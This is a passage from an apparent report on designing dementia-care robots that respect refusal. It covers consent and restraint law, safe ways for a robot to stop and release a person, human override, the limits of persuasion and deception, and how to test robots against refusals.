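A valid record also depends on whether the person can legally consent. Sarathy and colleagues explain that consent is no defence to a tort if the person who gave it lacked the capacity to do so. But people without capacity still agree and object, and four terms help to keep these cases apart:

- Consent is voluntary agreement by someone who has the capacity to make the decision and understands what will happen.
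- Proxy consent is agreement by someone with legal authority to decide for the person, such as an attorney or a guardian.
- Assent is agreement by a person who lacks capacity, for example when she holds out her arm for the sleeve.
- Dissent is an objection by a person who lacks capacity, whether she says no, pulls away or shuts her mouth.

Refusal covers both dissent and a "no" from someone with full capacity. The two can have different legal consequences, but a robot should stop for either.

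In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, Nordgren points out that someone with dementia may be competent in some matters and not in others, and that this can change over time. A woman who can no longer manage her money may still be able to decide that she is too warm for a cardigan. The robot's record should therefore never contain a permanent entry such as "lacks capacity". A qualified person should assess the person's capacity for each kind of care, and each entry should have a mandatory review date.

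Proxy consent doesn't cancel dissent. Suppose the woman's daughter has legal authority to make care decisions and agrees that the robot may dress her mother. This permits the robot to offer the cardigan. If her mother pulls away, she is still objecting, and whether anyone may use force is a separate legal question. The record needs one entry for the proxy's decision and another for the woman's response. A cautious robot could combine them as follows:

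| Daughter's decision | Mother's response | Robot's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Assents | Dress her |
| Agrees | Dissents | Stop and tell a carer |
| Agrees | Gives no clear response | Wait, and ask a carer who knows her |
| Refuses | Assents | Do not start, and tell a carer |

The third row matters most for people with advanced dementia, who may neither hold out an arm nor pull it away. A robot that treated the lack of an objection as assent would give the least protection to the people least able to object.

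### When human carers may use force

In England and Wales, section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* can give a carer the same protection from liability as if the person had been able to consent and had done so. The carer must have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the person has capacity, and must reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the care is in their best interests. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this does not excuse negligence, and a valid advance decision to refuse treatment takes priority.

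Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint means using or threatening force "to secure the doing of an act which P resists", where P is the person receiving care, or restricting the person's freedom of movement, even if they do not resist. The explanatory notes to section 6 give as examples pulling someone away from a road, fastening their seat belt in a car and sedating them for treatment.

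This definition sets no minimum force, so even a gentle 9 N pull on the sleeve can be restraint if the woman resists it. In a warm room, leaving the cardigan off would not harm her, so the force would not be justified. If her clothes are wet with urine, there is a real risk of harm, but a carer would still have to consider how soon the harm was likely to happen and whether a towel, a familiar face or another attempt in ten minutes might make force unnecessary.

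Both sections depend on what a carer reasonably believes, and neither mentions robots. Suppose a care worker starts the robot and leaves the room, and the woman begins to resist three minutes later. The care worker could hardly have reasonably believed that force was necessary against resistance that had not yet begun. This is an inference from the wording, not a court's ruling, but it is a strong reason for the robot to stop and fetch someone.

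Section 5 does not protect a carer who acts against a valid decision that an attorney or court-appointed deputy made within their authority. While a court considers the matter, however, the carer may still give life-sustaining treatment or do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a serious deterioration.

The eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* sets out federal rules for American nursing homes that take part in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Residents have the right to refuse or stop treatment, and to exercise their rights without coercion. A representative can decide for a resident only as far as a court, the law or the resident has allowed. Even when a court has found a resident incompetent, the representative must consider the resident's wishes.

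The eCFR section *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation* prohibits restraints that serve discipline or convenience and are not required to treat medical symptoms. If a restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive one for the shortest time and keep reviewing whether the resident needs it. The section also requires homes to report injuries of unknown source within 24 hours, or within two hours if the resident is seriously injured or the allegation involves abuse. This rule would cover an unexplained bruise found after a robot dressed a resident.

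The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces these rules, defines physical restraint for inspectors in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025). A physical restraint is attached to or next to the resident's body, cannot easily be removed by the resident, and restricts their movement or their access to their own body. A gripper that holds a sleeve with the woman's arm inside could meet all three criteria if she can't open it. A device can be a restraint under this definition even if staff didn't intend it to be one.

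When staff hold a confused resident's arms and legs to complete care that the resident is fighting, CMS classes this as restraint for convenience or discipline. It distinguishes this from briefly holding someone in an emergency to give immediate medical care that a practitioner has ordered. A relative cannot authorise restraint that no medical symptom requires. Under this guidance, a robot that held a resisting resident's arm to finish putting on a cardigan would be very hard to defend.

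*Trust-building interventions to home-dwelling persons with dementia who resist care* explains that Norwegian law requires health professionals to try to build trust before they use force on a patient who resists care and lacks the capacity to consent. They must describe these attempts on a form that goes to the county governor. A robot could supply part of this record, because it can log every question, explanation and pause. But the log would not show whether the patient came to trust the robot.

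The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges part of this approach. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and calls for safeguards that respect their rights, will and preferences. In 2014 the convention's monitoring committee concluded that states should replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with systems that support them in making their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests.

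Many governments do not accept this interpretation in full, and the Mental Capacity Act still relies on best interests. The two approaches would often lead to the same decision about the cardigan, because pulling away is evidence of what the woman wants and going without the cardigan will not harm her. Decisions about washing could differ. A woman who bathed daily for 70 years may now refuse every bath, but her lifelong habits are also evidence of her will. Nordgren cites advice from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that neither past nor present wishes should automatically take priority. The strength of the wishes, the importance of the decision and the person's distress all matter.

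### Involuntary care by human carers

Human carers often provide care without the person's agreement, even where the law is restrictive. In the 52% figure from Belgian home-care nurses, involuntary treatment can include medication as well as physical force, so the figure does not mean that carers forcibly wash or dress half of the people with dementia who live at home.

The person who requests involuntary treatment is often not the one who carries it out. *Autonomy conquers all* cites research in which general practitioners most often requested it (47%) and nurses most often applied it (81%). A nurse who uses force feels the person pull away and can decide to stop. If a robot applied the force, nobody would feel the resistance, and the request might come from someone outside the room.

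Official records contain far fewer cases than the Belgian survey would suggest. Researchers collected 116 decisions on forced treatment and care from nine Norwegian county governors' offices for 2015 and 2016. The figures are not directly comparable because the countries and definitions differ, but interviews suggest that carers do not record everything.

Most of the 18 Norwegian nurses interviewed for *Autonomy conquers all* said that they should not and could not use coercion, but some then described using it. They had given people sedatives before moving them from chair to bed, and had forcibly cleaned people who were lying in faeces. One nurse said of such a case that "it would be wrong not to do it". The nurses seldom documented these acts as forced care and did not usually assess whether the person had the capacity to decide.

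A robot trained to imitate carers would learn from the times they dressed people against their will as well as from their patience. The recordings might not mark which dressings were involuntary, since the carers often did not think of them that way. Developers would have to obtain the person's own response for each recording and exclude examples in which a carer had overpowered the person.

### May a robot ever continue?

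One position is that a robot should never continue against a refusal. Nordgren's argument supports this, although he wrote mainly about carers who press people to accept technology. He holds that carers should normally accept a "no". They may consider coercion only as a last resort, for people with the most advanced dementia and for urgent care essential to survival, health or hygiene. He would rule out coercion for robots, because robots are not essential in this way and a human carer is a better alternative.

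That argument was easier to make in 2017, when robots seemed likely to supplement ordinary care. If a robot does the washing and feeding, its care is essential. The argument then depends on whether a human carer is available, so staffing matters as much as the robot's design.

In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that a robot can judge which situations are dangerous enough to justify restraint. A robot allowed to take matches from someone's hand might also take away a bottle of alcohol in case the person gets drunk and falls. They call this possible outcome "authoritarian robotics". If a robot stopped an older person from moving around at home, this could amount to imprisonment without trial, bypassing the legal procedures that carers must follow.

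But Sharkey and Sharkey describe a case in which a strict ban seems wrong, where a robot could stop someone who is about to walk into heavy traffic. They argue that a person controlling the robot would be irresponsible not to use it. They find the case harder if the robot acts by itself, because its judgement may be wrong.

A comparable emergency in dressing would be scalding tea spilled on the woman's sleeve. She clutches the sleeve and screams when the robot tries to remove it. A care worker in the room could reasonably decide that the sleeve must come off at once and tell the robot to hold the cuff while the worker frees the woman's arm. This permission would cover only that act and end once the sleeve was off. It would not allow the robot to put a dry cardigan on her afterwards.

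The legal idea of presumed consent would not justify such force if the woman had clearly refused. Sarathy and colleagues explain that it applies when someone has not consented but would if asked, as when a passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car. To continue after a refusal, the carer would need a rule that allows force despite an objection, such as section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act. Such rules are narrow because they override what someone has said.

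Having a human present is a safeguard only if that person can see the woman, stop the robot and refuse to approve the force. A supervisor who approves requests from 20 rooms on a screen might soon do so out of habit. A robot could also make force more common by making it easier. A care worker alone with a strong, frightened man may have to leave and try later because she cannot hold him. With a robot's help, she could hold him. The care home should therefore review every use of force, not only those that cause injury.

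Others object that stopping can itself be neglect. US federal rules define neglect as failing to provide goods and services that a resident needs to avoid physical harm, pain or distress. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, describe a carer's dilemma when someone with dementia refuses to bathe. Respecting the refusal risks a urinary tract infection and social exclusion, while overriding it takes away the person's control. They report that carers often put preventing harm before independence and privacy.

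Stopping care when a person resists can have serious consequences, as the Norwegian studies show. One nurse described a woman who had once cared greatly about her appearance but had not showered for over a year. Another woman, Anna, was diagnosed with dementia in 2007 and strongly resisted help with washing. Carers tried for years to balance closeness and distance, but her health deteriorated, and in December 2015 they admitted her to a nursing home against her will. Respecting each refusal may lead to greater force later, although using force earlier might have made Anna more afraid of her carers.

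This is a strong objection to a robot that stops and does nothing more, but a much weaker argument for one that continues despite resistance, because the care home's duty is to make sure the woman receives care, and a person can still provide it. The robot should report the refusal, say how urgent the need appears, and keep asking for help until someone answers. If nobody can come in time, the care home should not have left her with the robot as her only carer.

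The most defensible rule is that a robot must never decide by itself to continue against a refusal. A person in the room may authorise limited force in an emergency, if the law allows that person to use it. This rule will sometimes leave someone wet or unwashed for longer than a more forceful robot would. But staff can see and correct the delay, while they may see no obvious sign that a robot has wrongly overridden someone.

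### Persuasion and white lies

When someone refuses care, human carers usually try other approaches before using force. Nordgren lists eight ways of influencing a person who refuses: adapting information to them, rephrasing the question, giving reasons, nudging (presenting the same choice more attractively), offering a reward, appealing to a doctor's authority, deceiving them, and coercing them. He thinks carers could use the first four to encourage someone to accept a robot, and perhaps rewards and authority too. He rejects deception and coercion.

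A robot also needs to use the milder methods carefully. One of Nordgren's rephrased questions, "This is fine, isn't it?", invites a "yes", and someone who has lost track of the conversation may agree because that is the easiest answer. The robot would then record consent that means very little. "Would you like your cardigan on?" is better because the person can say yes or no equally easily.

Offering a person something pleasant can be honest. Norwegian carers sometimes served coffee and cake before they offered help with washing. A robot could play a woman's favourite song while it waits, provided that the song continues if she refuses to put on a cardigan, because stopping the music whenever she says no would punish her for refusing.

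Lies are common in dementia care. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) describes "therapeutic lying", in which a carer lies for the person's benefit, such as by telling someone who asks for a long-dead parent that the parent will come tomorrow. The paper also cites research on informal restraint in Norwegian nursing homes. Staff showed residents photographs to distract them during washing, told white lies, pressured them, promised rewards or threatened to send them back to their rooms. Some staff put residents in chairs too deep for them to get out of.

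Cox and colleagues describe two camps on whether robots should deceive people. Opponents fear that people will become too dependent on robots, lose human relationships or lose their sense of reality. Supporters regard some deception as necessary or inevitable, because a robot that fully copied a good human carer would sometimes lie. In later dementia, correcting a false belief can cause fresh grief each time, so it would be cruel for a robot to tell someone every morning that their mother is dead.

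A robot can avoid cruelty without lying to obtain consent. If a woman asks for her mother, it could say, "You're thinking about your mother. What was she like?" This does not answer her question, and some people would call it evasive, but the robot is not using it to get her to agree to care. If the robot instead tells her that her mother is coming and she needs to get dressed, and she then holds out her arm, she has agreed because of a visit that will not happen. The robot should not record this as valid consent.

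Distraction is harder to judge. Photographs may calm a woman who finds washing frightening, and the robot does not have to say anything false. But they may also stop her from noticing that someone is washing her after she refused. A reasonable test is whether she agreed to be washed before the photographs appeared and can still make the robot stop while she looks at them.

Robots could also deceive people more systematically than human carers do. Cox and colleagues note that a lie may lose its effect with repetition, so a robot might need the freedom to invent new ones. It would also have to judge whether each person was confused enough for a lie to be kinder than the truth. A robot trained with a reward each time someone said yes could learn which relative's name made a person hold out her arm, even if no developer intended it.

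Kubota and colleagues report that carers may imagine using robots to encourage people to eat or bathe when they do not want to. A robot could do this patiently and without threats, but it could also keep asking all morning. Developers should therefore limit persuasion as well as force. After a refusal, the robot might give one honest explanation and offer one alternative, then leave the person alone until a carer decides when someone should ask again. The record should include the robot's exact words so that the carer can tell whether the person changed their mind or gave in to repeated requests.

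## Stopping, letting go and human override

A robot has to let go of a person before it can leave them alone, and halting its motors may not release them. If the robot stops partway through dressing someone, for example, its gripper may still be holding a sleeve with the person's arm in it.

### Three kinds of stop

Machine-safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop, numbered 0 to 2. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop slows the arm under control and cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in place.

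Cutting the power works even if the software has crashed. If the arm has brakes, its joints then lock; otherwise, it sinks under its own weight and the weight of whatever it is carrying. Springs balance the arm of the feeding robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, so it doesn't drop when someone presses the stop button. Springs matched to an arm's own weight would not also hold up a person.

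Stopping a robot to protect someone leaves any existing force in place and can make it harder for that person to get free. Suppose the sleeve is tight at the woman's elbow and the gripper is pulling with 18 N when the robot stops. If the motors hold the same target, they keep pulling with 18 N. If brakes lock the joints, the cloth stays just as tight and the robot's arm can no longer yield. Suppose the cloth also stretches like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m (an illustrative figure). If she draws her arm back by 2 cm, the pull rises by about 5 N when the controller still yields at 300 N/m, but by 40 N when the joints are locked.

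With the power on, the robot can do better by reducing the pull before opening the gripper. The controller resets its target to the gripper's measured position, and the tight cloth draws the gripper back by just under a centimetre, which reduces the pull to about 2 N. The controller must also clear any accumulated integral term, or the motors will start pulling again.

Freezing is just as bad during feeding and lifting. If the arm locks while a spoon is between the person's teeth, the spoon can't move with them when they cough or turn away, so it presses against their teeth and gums. If the robot freezes during a lift, the person hangs with their weight on a few narrow areas of skin until somebody works out how to get them down.

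Miller and colleagues report that AIREC, their lifting humanoid, halts if its balance point moves outside the area its base supports. Halting is meant to keep the robot from tipping over, but it leaves the person in the robot's arms. The robot's control policy also isn't trained in what to do next, because a training episode ends as soon as the robot tips over.

### A safe exit from each phase

A safe exit is the sequence of movements that takes the person from mid-routine to a position where the robot can let go. Developers have to plan one for each phase of the routine, because a movement that frees a hand from a cuff in one phase may trap an elbow in another.

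*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot whose users can change its routine by asking in ordinary language. A language model translates the request into changes to the routine, but the only steps it can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture and a retraction. The robot may use an added retraction only from a limited set of positions that the researchers have tested. This is sensible because an arm that withdraws from an untested position might swing past the user's face. A stricter rule for care robots would bar them from entering any phase from which they have no tested exit.

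The exits below are proposals, and a nurse or occupational therapist would have to adapt them to the person.

| Task and phase | Danger if the robot freezes | Safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing, cuff over the hand | The cuff traps the thumb | Slacken the cuff and hold it open while she draws her hand out |
| Dressing, sleeve at the elbow | Tight cloth holds the bent arm | Ease the sleeve back towards the hand, then open the gripper |
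| Dressing, one sleeve on | The cardigan pulls her shoulder back | Let go, leave the cardigan hanging and call a carer |
| Dressing, jumper over the head | Cloth covers her nose and mouth | Uncover her face by the shorter way, then let go |
| Feeding, spoon approaching | She may lean into the spoon | Draw back along the same path |
| Feeding, spoon in the open mouth | The spoon hits her teeth or palate if she moves | Follow her head softly and withdraw straight out |
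| Feeding, teeth closed on the spoon | The spoon acts as a lever | Support the spoon without pulling, then withdraw when the jaw opens |
| Washing, cloth on the skin | Pressure stays on one spot | Lift the cloth straight off without dragging it |
| Washing, robot holding up a limb | The joint tires or strains | Lower the limb onto a support, then let go |
| Washing, skin wet or soapy | She gets cold or slips | Turn off the water, keep her supported, offer a towel and call a carer |
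| Lifting, arms sliding under her | The robot's arms press into her back | Draw the arms out slowly |
| Lifting, just clear of the bed | She hangs from the robot's arms | Lower her back onto the bed |
| Lifting, between bed and chair | As above, with further to fall | Hold her securely and move slowly to the nearest safe surface |
| Lifting, half in the chair | She slides off the edge | Finish lowering her, check that she is stable, then let go |

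In two of these phases the robot has to keep going for a moment, because it can't stop with a jumper over her face or let go while she is on the edge of a seat. It may continue only until she is safe, even if the routine is unfinished. Once her face is clear, the robot leaves the jumper where it is. If she refused the chair, a carer can ask whether she wants to go back to bed.

The person may also resist as the robot withdraws. If she grips the sleeve while the robot is easing it back, the robot should open its gripper and leave the sleeve half on.

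Some release mechanisms also have to work without power or software. The fork holder on the FEAST robot has a weak point designed to snap under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the user's mouth, detached from the robot. The default fork is soft silicone. The breakaway holder is a good last resort, although someone who can't use their hands or spit out the tip will still need help quickly. Many electric hoists have a manual release that lowers the person when the power fails. A humanoid that carries people in its arms would need an equivalent release that one carer could operate while the robot is still bearing the person's weight.

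### What a human can stop in time

In the earlier sleeve example, the 300 N/m spring adds 15 N of force for every second the target keeps moving at 5 cm per second.

| What stops the pull | Delay | Extra force |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reaction to a force threshold | 0.1 s | 1.5 N |
| Person watching, with a hand on the button | 1.5 s | 22.5 N |
| Carer who has to cross the room first | 5 s | 75 N |

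The delays are illustrative, and a tired or distracted person would take longer. With these delays, the gripper's force rises fifteen times as much before a person stops it as before the automatic stop. If the gripper was already pulling with 10 N when the woman resisted, the person with a hand on the button would stop it at 32.5 N.

Keeping the target at most 3 cm ahead of the gripper limits the pull to 9 N, whether the carer takes two seconds or twenty to respond. This automatic limit gives the carer time to notice that the woman is crying.

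A carer may not be able to stop a robot in time to prevent an injury. Someone who slips from a robot's arms 80 cm above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds, before a watching carer could press a stop button. If a robot's rigid arm is pressing a person's forearm against a bed rail, the force becomes dangerous within a tenth of a second. A spoon moving at 10 cm per second travels 15 cm while a person reacts, so a stop button is little use once the spoon is close to the lips.

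Human override suits dangers that develop slowly or that sensors can't recognise. A carer can stop a robot that is dressing the wrong person, or that keeps coming back with a cardigan the person has refused. The person being dressed can also stop it if they change their mind, which no force sensor could detect before they moved. Clamping, slipping, sudden jerks and software faults need an automatic response.

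To catch faults, a feeding robot from the University of Washington has a watchdog, a small program that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop are still connected. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that the robot stops moving if it receives no "all clear" from this program for half a second. This is safer than relying on a stop message, which a broken connection could block. In the sleeve example, a half-second delay would add 7.5 N of force, so the robot needs a faster force threshold as well as the watchdog.

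### Stop controls the person can use

Nanavati and colleagues tested their robot with six people who had motor impairments, each of whom ate a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. One of them, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury, also ate ten meals with it at home over five days. His emergency stop was a standard accessibility button that the researchers placed near him before each meal. Users could also pause the robot at any time through an app on their own phone or tablet, then choose what it did next or steer it themselves.

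The person could also stop the robot by pushing the fork away. The robot abandoned its approach to the face if the force on the fork exceeded 1 N, and most other movements if it exceeded 4 N. A person who can barely move could produce 1 N by turning their head. But the force sensor is in the fork assembly, so a push against the robot's elbow might not register. A dressing or lifting robot would need to detect a push anywhere on its arms.

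The controls that people with paralysis rely on can fail during a meal. Users who controlled the app by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't do so while chewing or talking. Noise can disrupt speech recognition, and the phone or wireless network can stop working. One participant struggled with full-screen pop-ups that kept appearing over the app. In the older feeding study, some people clicked the touchscreen several times because the buttons didn't show whether a click had registered.

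The robot should have a physical stop button that doesn't depend on the app. The button should respond at once with a sound or a light, and a second press must never restart the robot, because people press again when they think nothing has happened.

A very sensitive control can stop the robot by accident. In an early study of the bite-timing sensors developed by Padmanabha and colleagues, this happened when participants opened their mouths as the spoon arrived. For later sessions with two people who had motor impairments, the researchers made the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This suits someone who has just opened their mouth for food, but a person who changes their mind at 4 cm can no longer stop the spoon through those sensors. They need another control that works over the last 5 cm.

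The difficulty is smaller if stopping and starting use different signals. One of the people who helped design FEAST wanted to request a bite by holding his mouth open for a long time, because an ordinary open mouth would trigger the robot whenever he talked. A strict signal like this suits starting, because a mistake puts a fork in front of someone's face, but a stop signal can be much looser because a mistaken stop wastes only a few seconds.

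All of these users understood the robot and wanted to be fed. With a woman who has advanced dementia and can't use a button, the robot has to stop when she says "no", turns her head away or pushes it.

### Carers and remote operators as supervisors

A carer in the room can see distress that the robot misses and can help the person out of the sleeve. FEAST provides a separate emergency stop for the experimenter, so that a helper doesn't have to reach across the user to press the user's. A care robot should also have a separate stop for the carer, and another on the robot itself for anyone who comes in.

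Nobody has shown that a carer would be watching at the right moment. During one meal at home, the man's caregiver did the laundry, one of the benefits he had hoped for. An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from complete dependence to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver stays on standby and helps now and then. Researchers were also present at every meal. Over the six meals outside the home, users resolved 47 problems themselves and researchers intervened 24 times. Most of these problems probably had little to do with safety, as they included missed bites and mistaken clicks, but the study did not test the robot without researchers present.

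People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A carer who has seen a robot complete 499 dressings without trouble has little reason to watch the next one closely.

The man who used the robot at home could watch television while it fed him, but he couldn't work. He had expected not to pay attention to it, but he said, "I had to pay attention to it." He had good reason to watch, because the fork was coming towards his face, and on some days he didn't trust the robot's face detection enough to let it approach by itself. A care worker who supervises someone else's dressing has less at stake and more distractions. The robot also needed his help often. If it had needed help only once a month, he might have stopped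 watching, but nobody has tested that with care robots.

Developers can reduce the need for constant attention from carers, for example by having the robot call the carer back just before a step that is hard to stop partway, such as pulling a jumper over the person's head or lifting them clear of the bed, and wait until the carer confirms that they are there. Staff could also practise using the stop button and manual release every week, so that they don't use them for the first time in an emergency.

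Stopping the robot in time is hardest for a remote operator, because video arrives late, cameras miss what is under the blanket, and the operator may be supervising other rooms. If the link adds half a second each way to a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the pull on the sleeve grows by 37.5 N before the stop takes effect. Remote operators are better suited to deciding what should happen after a stop. The robot must be able to carry out its safe exit without outside instructions in case the connection fails.

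### Anyone may stop, few may restart

Commands will sometimes conflict, as when a woman says "stop" while her daughter says "keep going, she's nearly done". A sound rule is that a stop command from anyone overrides anyone else's command to continue, and only a few people may restart the robot.

| Who or what | May stop the robot | May restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The person receiving care | Always | By agreeing to the next step |
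| Carer in the room | Always | Only if the person agrees |
| Relative or visitor | Always | No |
| Remote operator | Always | No, but may start the safe exit |
| The robot's own sensors | Always | Only after a cause that is clearly harmless, such as a freed cuff |

The one exception to the carer's row is the narrow emergency in which the law lets a person in the room use limited force.

A visitor could misuse the rule by stopping a robot that is feeding someone who wants to eat. The delay is annoying but easy to fix, because the person being fed can restart the robot by saying she wants the next bite. If she can't speak, a carer can come and ask her.

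If the robot is told to stop during a lift, it must lower the person to the nearest safe surface. If a frightened person shouts "let go of me" a metre above the floor, the robot should say that it is putting her down, and do so. It should not follow a carer's command to continue to the chair unless the chair is the nearest safe surface.

Many robots restart by themselves. The robot built by Wu and colleagues turned its knife away and backed off when someone approached, then resumed work once they had left, which is reasonable with a passer-by. FEAST picks up the next bite if the user presses nothing for ten seconds, a delay users can set to anything from 5 to 100 seconds. It can also repeat a bite or a sip after a similar countdown. By default it then asks the user to confirm before it brings food to the mouth, and waits for the mouth to open, so pressing nothing doesn't by itself lead to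 feeding.

A countdown that lets the robot continue automatically saves effort at every bite for someone whose hands don't work well. After a stop, though, the robot would be treating silence as permission to continue, and a person who is upset, confused or exhausted may well be silent. A care robot should therefore cancel every countdown when anyone stops it, and a language model that adapts the routine should not be able to switch countdowns back on.

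### Retries, waiting and calling a human

If the gripper drops the cuff while the woman is holding out her arm, two or three more attempts do no harm, as long as she is still willing. Even willing users dislike a robot that keeps trying after it fails. The man who ate at home said he would have been frustrated if the robot had failed and "just kept on doing it and doing it", but he could take over the controls.

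After a person refuses care, the robot must make no further attempts until somebody has asked them again. How the software counts attempts matters as much as the limit. If the planner counts by task, it can drop "put on the blue cardigan" and start "keep her warm" with a new set of attempts. If each robot keeps its own count, three robots could each offer her a cardigan within ten minutes, even with a limit of one attempt. All the robots in a home should therefore share one count for each person and kind of care.

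Backhouse and colleagues list leaving and returning later among carers' strategies but give no waiting time, so developers have to choose one based on how urgent the care is. If a person refuses a cardigan in a warm room, the robot can wait until they mention being cold. Changing wet clothes can't be left all morning, so a carer should come within minutes, even if only to decide that a longer wait is acceptable.

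The robot should be careful about saying when it will return. Some of the literature suggests that arranging the next visit builds trust, but Backhouse and colleagues left this out of their theory after interviews with carers and others. A home-care worker described how arriving late had unsettled a man who was expecting the visit. A robot that says it will return at nine but is charging its battery then would unsettle the person in the same way.

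When the robot reports a refusal, it should also tell staff whether the person is safe where they are. If nobody answers within a set time, the call should go to another member of staff. A robot that is holding someone mid-lift cannot wait for an answer, so it should call staff while it completes the exit from the lift.

### Changing the method of care

When the carer arrives, trying the same thing more firmly is rarely the best option. The main evidence comes from bathing, which provokes more distress than any other kind of personal care. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of residents with dementia become aggressive or agitated while bathing. Many remain upset for hours.

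In 2004, Sloane and colleagues published a randomised trial of two alternatives to usual bathing care, with 73 residents who became agitated during bathing and 37 nursing assistants in 15 American nursing homes. In person-centred showering, staff adapted the shower to each resident's preferences and comfort. In a towel bath, they washed the resident in bed with warm, damp towels and kept the body covered. A comparison group received usual care. Gozalo and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% with person-centred showers and by 60% with towel baths. It fell by 7% in the comparison group, which could have been due to chance.

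These effects are large but less certain than they look. The percentages compare each group with its own behaviour before the change. NICE's *Dementia* (2017), an evidence review for the body that issues health guidance in England, compares the groups with each other and counts agitation as well as aggression. The share of bath time that residents spent agitated or aggressive was 8.9 percentage points lower with person-centred showers than with usual care, but the data are compatible with anything from 23.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. For towel baths, it was 11.2 points lower, with a range from 23.9 points lower to 1.5 points higher. NICE rates both results as low-quality evidence, and the trial, with only 24 or 25 residents in each group, was too small to give a precise answer.

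A larger study tested whether the approach works outside a closely managed trial. Between 2009 and 2011, Gozalo and colleagues observed 240 residents with dementia in six nursing homes in New York State. A few staff in each home learned the methods in two days and trained their colleagues. The share of bath time with any physical or verbal aggression or agitation fell by 18.6%, mostly because residents shouted, protested or called for help less. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, physical aggression fell from 5.1% to 3.4% of bath time, a drop that could have been due to chance.

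With the gentler methods, baths became about a minute and a half shorter on average, and baths in bed fell from 14.5 to 10.3 minutes. This offers some reassurance to care homes that worry about losing time to stopping and asking. Among the 101 residents with complete medication records, the number taking antipsychotic drugs fell from 29 to 20. But about half of the original residents died, moved away or dropped out for other reasons before the end, and neither study compared gentle methods with deliberate force. The studies show that changing the usual method can reduce distress, and it would be surprising if insisting did better.

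A resident who is quieter during a bath has not necessarily agreed to it. In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) examine how the training video behind this programme portrays resistance and which responses it presents as proper nursing. They point out that the video's assumptions about bathing and refusal have had little critical attention. Someone who refuses a shower may accept a towel bath because it is warmer and more private, or may not want to wash at all that day, so the carer has to ask.

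A robot built to give showers has only one way to wash someone. If the person resists, it can lower the water pressure, warm the room or slow down, but it can't wash them in bed with towels or find the care worker they trust. It can hand over to a carer early, while the person is still calm, and report what they objected to. If the carer knows that a woman refused the shower when the water touched her head, for example, they can leave her hair for another day and offer a wash at the basin.

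## Safety tests and product rules

A care home can't tell from a demonstration whether a robot will let go when someone refuses, because the people in demonstrations usually want to be dressed. A useful test has to include refusals, but testers should not provoke them in people who can't consent to take part. Most of the refusals therefore have to come from simulated people, mannequins and actors. People who need care should take part only after the robot has passed the tests with them.

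### Four stages of testing

Testing starts in simulation because nobody can get hurt there. Existing simulations need to change so that the simulated person can react to the robot and resist. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the person's arm moved along a fixed path between two poses whatever the robot did. They ran 1,680 trials for each method, covering 14 movements, three garments and four body sizes, with each combination repeated ten times. Adding six forms of refusal to the same set-up would take another 720 trials for each method.

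The simulated person has to react to the robot. She might pull back with 3 N, pull 2 N harder for every second the sleeve keeps advancing, and relax within a second of the robot letting go. Some simulated people should be too weak to pull with more than 5 N, and some should say no without moving. Others should stop resisting after 20 seconds, so the test catches a robot that waits for people to tire.

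Each refusal trial needs a matching trial in which a similar movement has a harmless cause, such as a spasm. The person should cooperate throughout some other trials, because otherwise a robot that never dressed anyone would pass. Simulation can show whether the robot stops and how often it tries again. It is much less reliable for measuring force, since current simulators do not accurately model how cloth pulls on a moving arm.

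Testers can use an instrumented mannequin to simulate a person who resists. Sensors under its sleeve, at the thumb, forearm, elbow and upper arm, can register a squeeze that the robot's wrist sensor misses. Motors pull its arm back at a set speed and strength, and a loudspeaker plays the word "no". Testers should interrupt every phase of the routine, then repeat the tests with the power cut, the network disconnected or the microphone muted, to check that the safe exit still works. A lifting test needs a mannequin of realistic weight with loose limbs, unlike the light, partly bound one that AIREC carried.

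Actors can refuse in ways that a mannequin can't. Their scripts should draw on the thirteen behaviours in the nursing scale, including quiet ones such as crying or holding on to the bed rail. Experienced carers could coach the actors. Each actor keeps a stop switch in one hand and refuses at a random moment that the robot's operators don't know. Two observers who haven't seen the robot's log then mark on the video when the refusal began. However, actors don't have frail skin, and they may refuse more clearly than a frightened person with dementia would.

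The last stage involves volunteers from the group the robot is meant for, starting with people who have physical impairments and can consent for themselves. When people with dementia join, researchers should record refusals that occur naturally and not try to cause any. An independent monitor, not employed by the manufacturer, watches the person and holds a stop control that works separately from the robot's software. The person should have one too, if they can use it.

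The monitor will often stop the robot before the robot has had time to react, which protects the person but makes the trial harder to score. The robot passes if the log shows that it had begun to stop within its time limit, and fails if the limit expired first. If the monitor acted before the limit and the robot had not yet reacted, the result is unknown, and researchers should not count it as a success.

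### Pass criteria

The values below are proposals. Clinicians and people who receive care should help to set the final ones.

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
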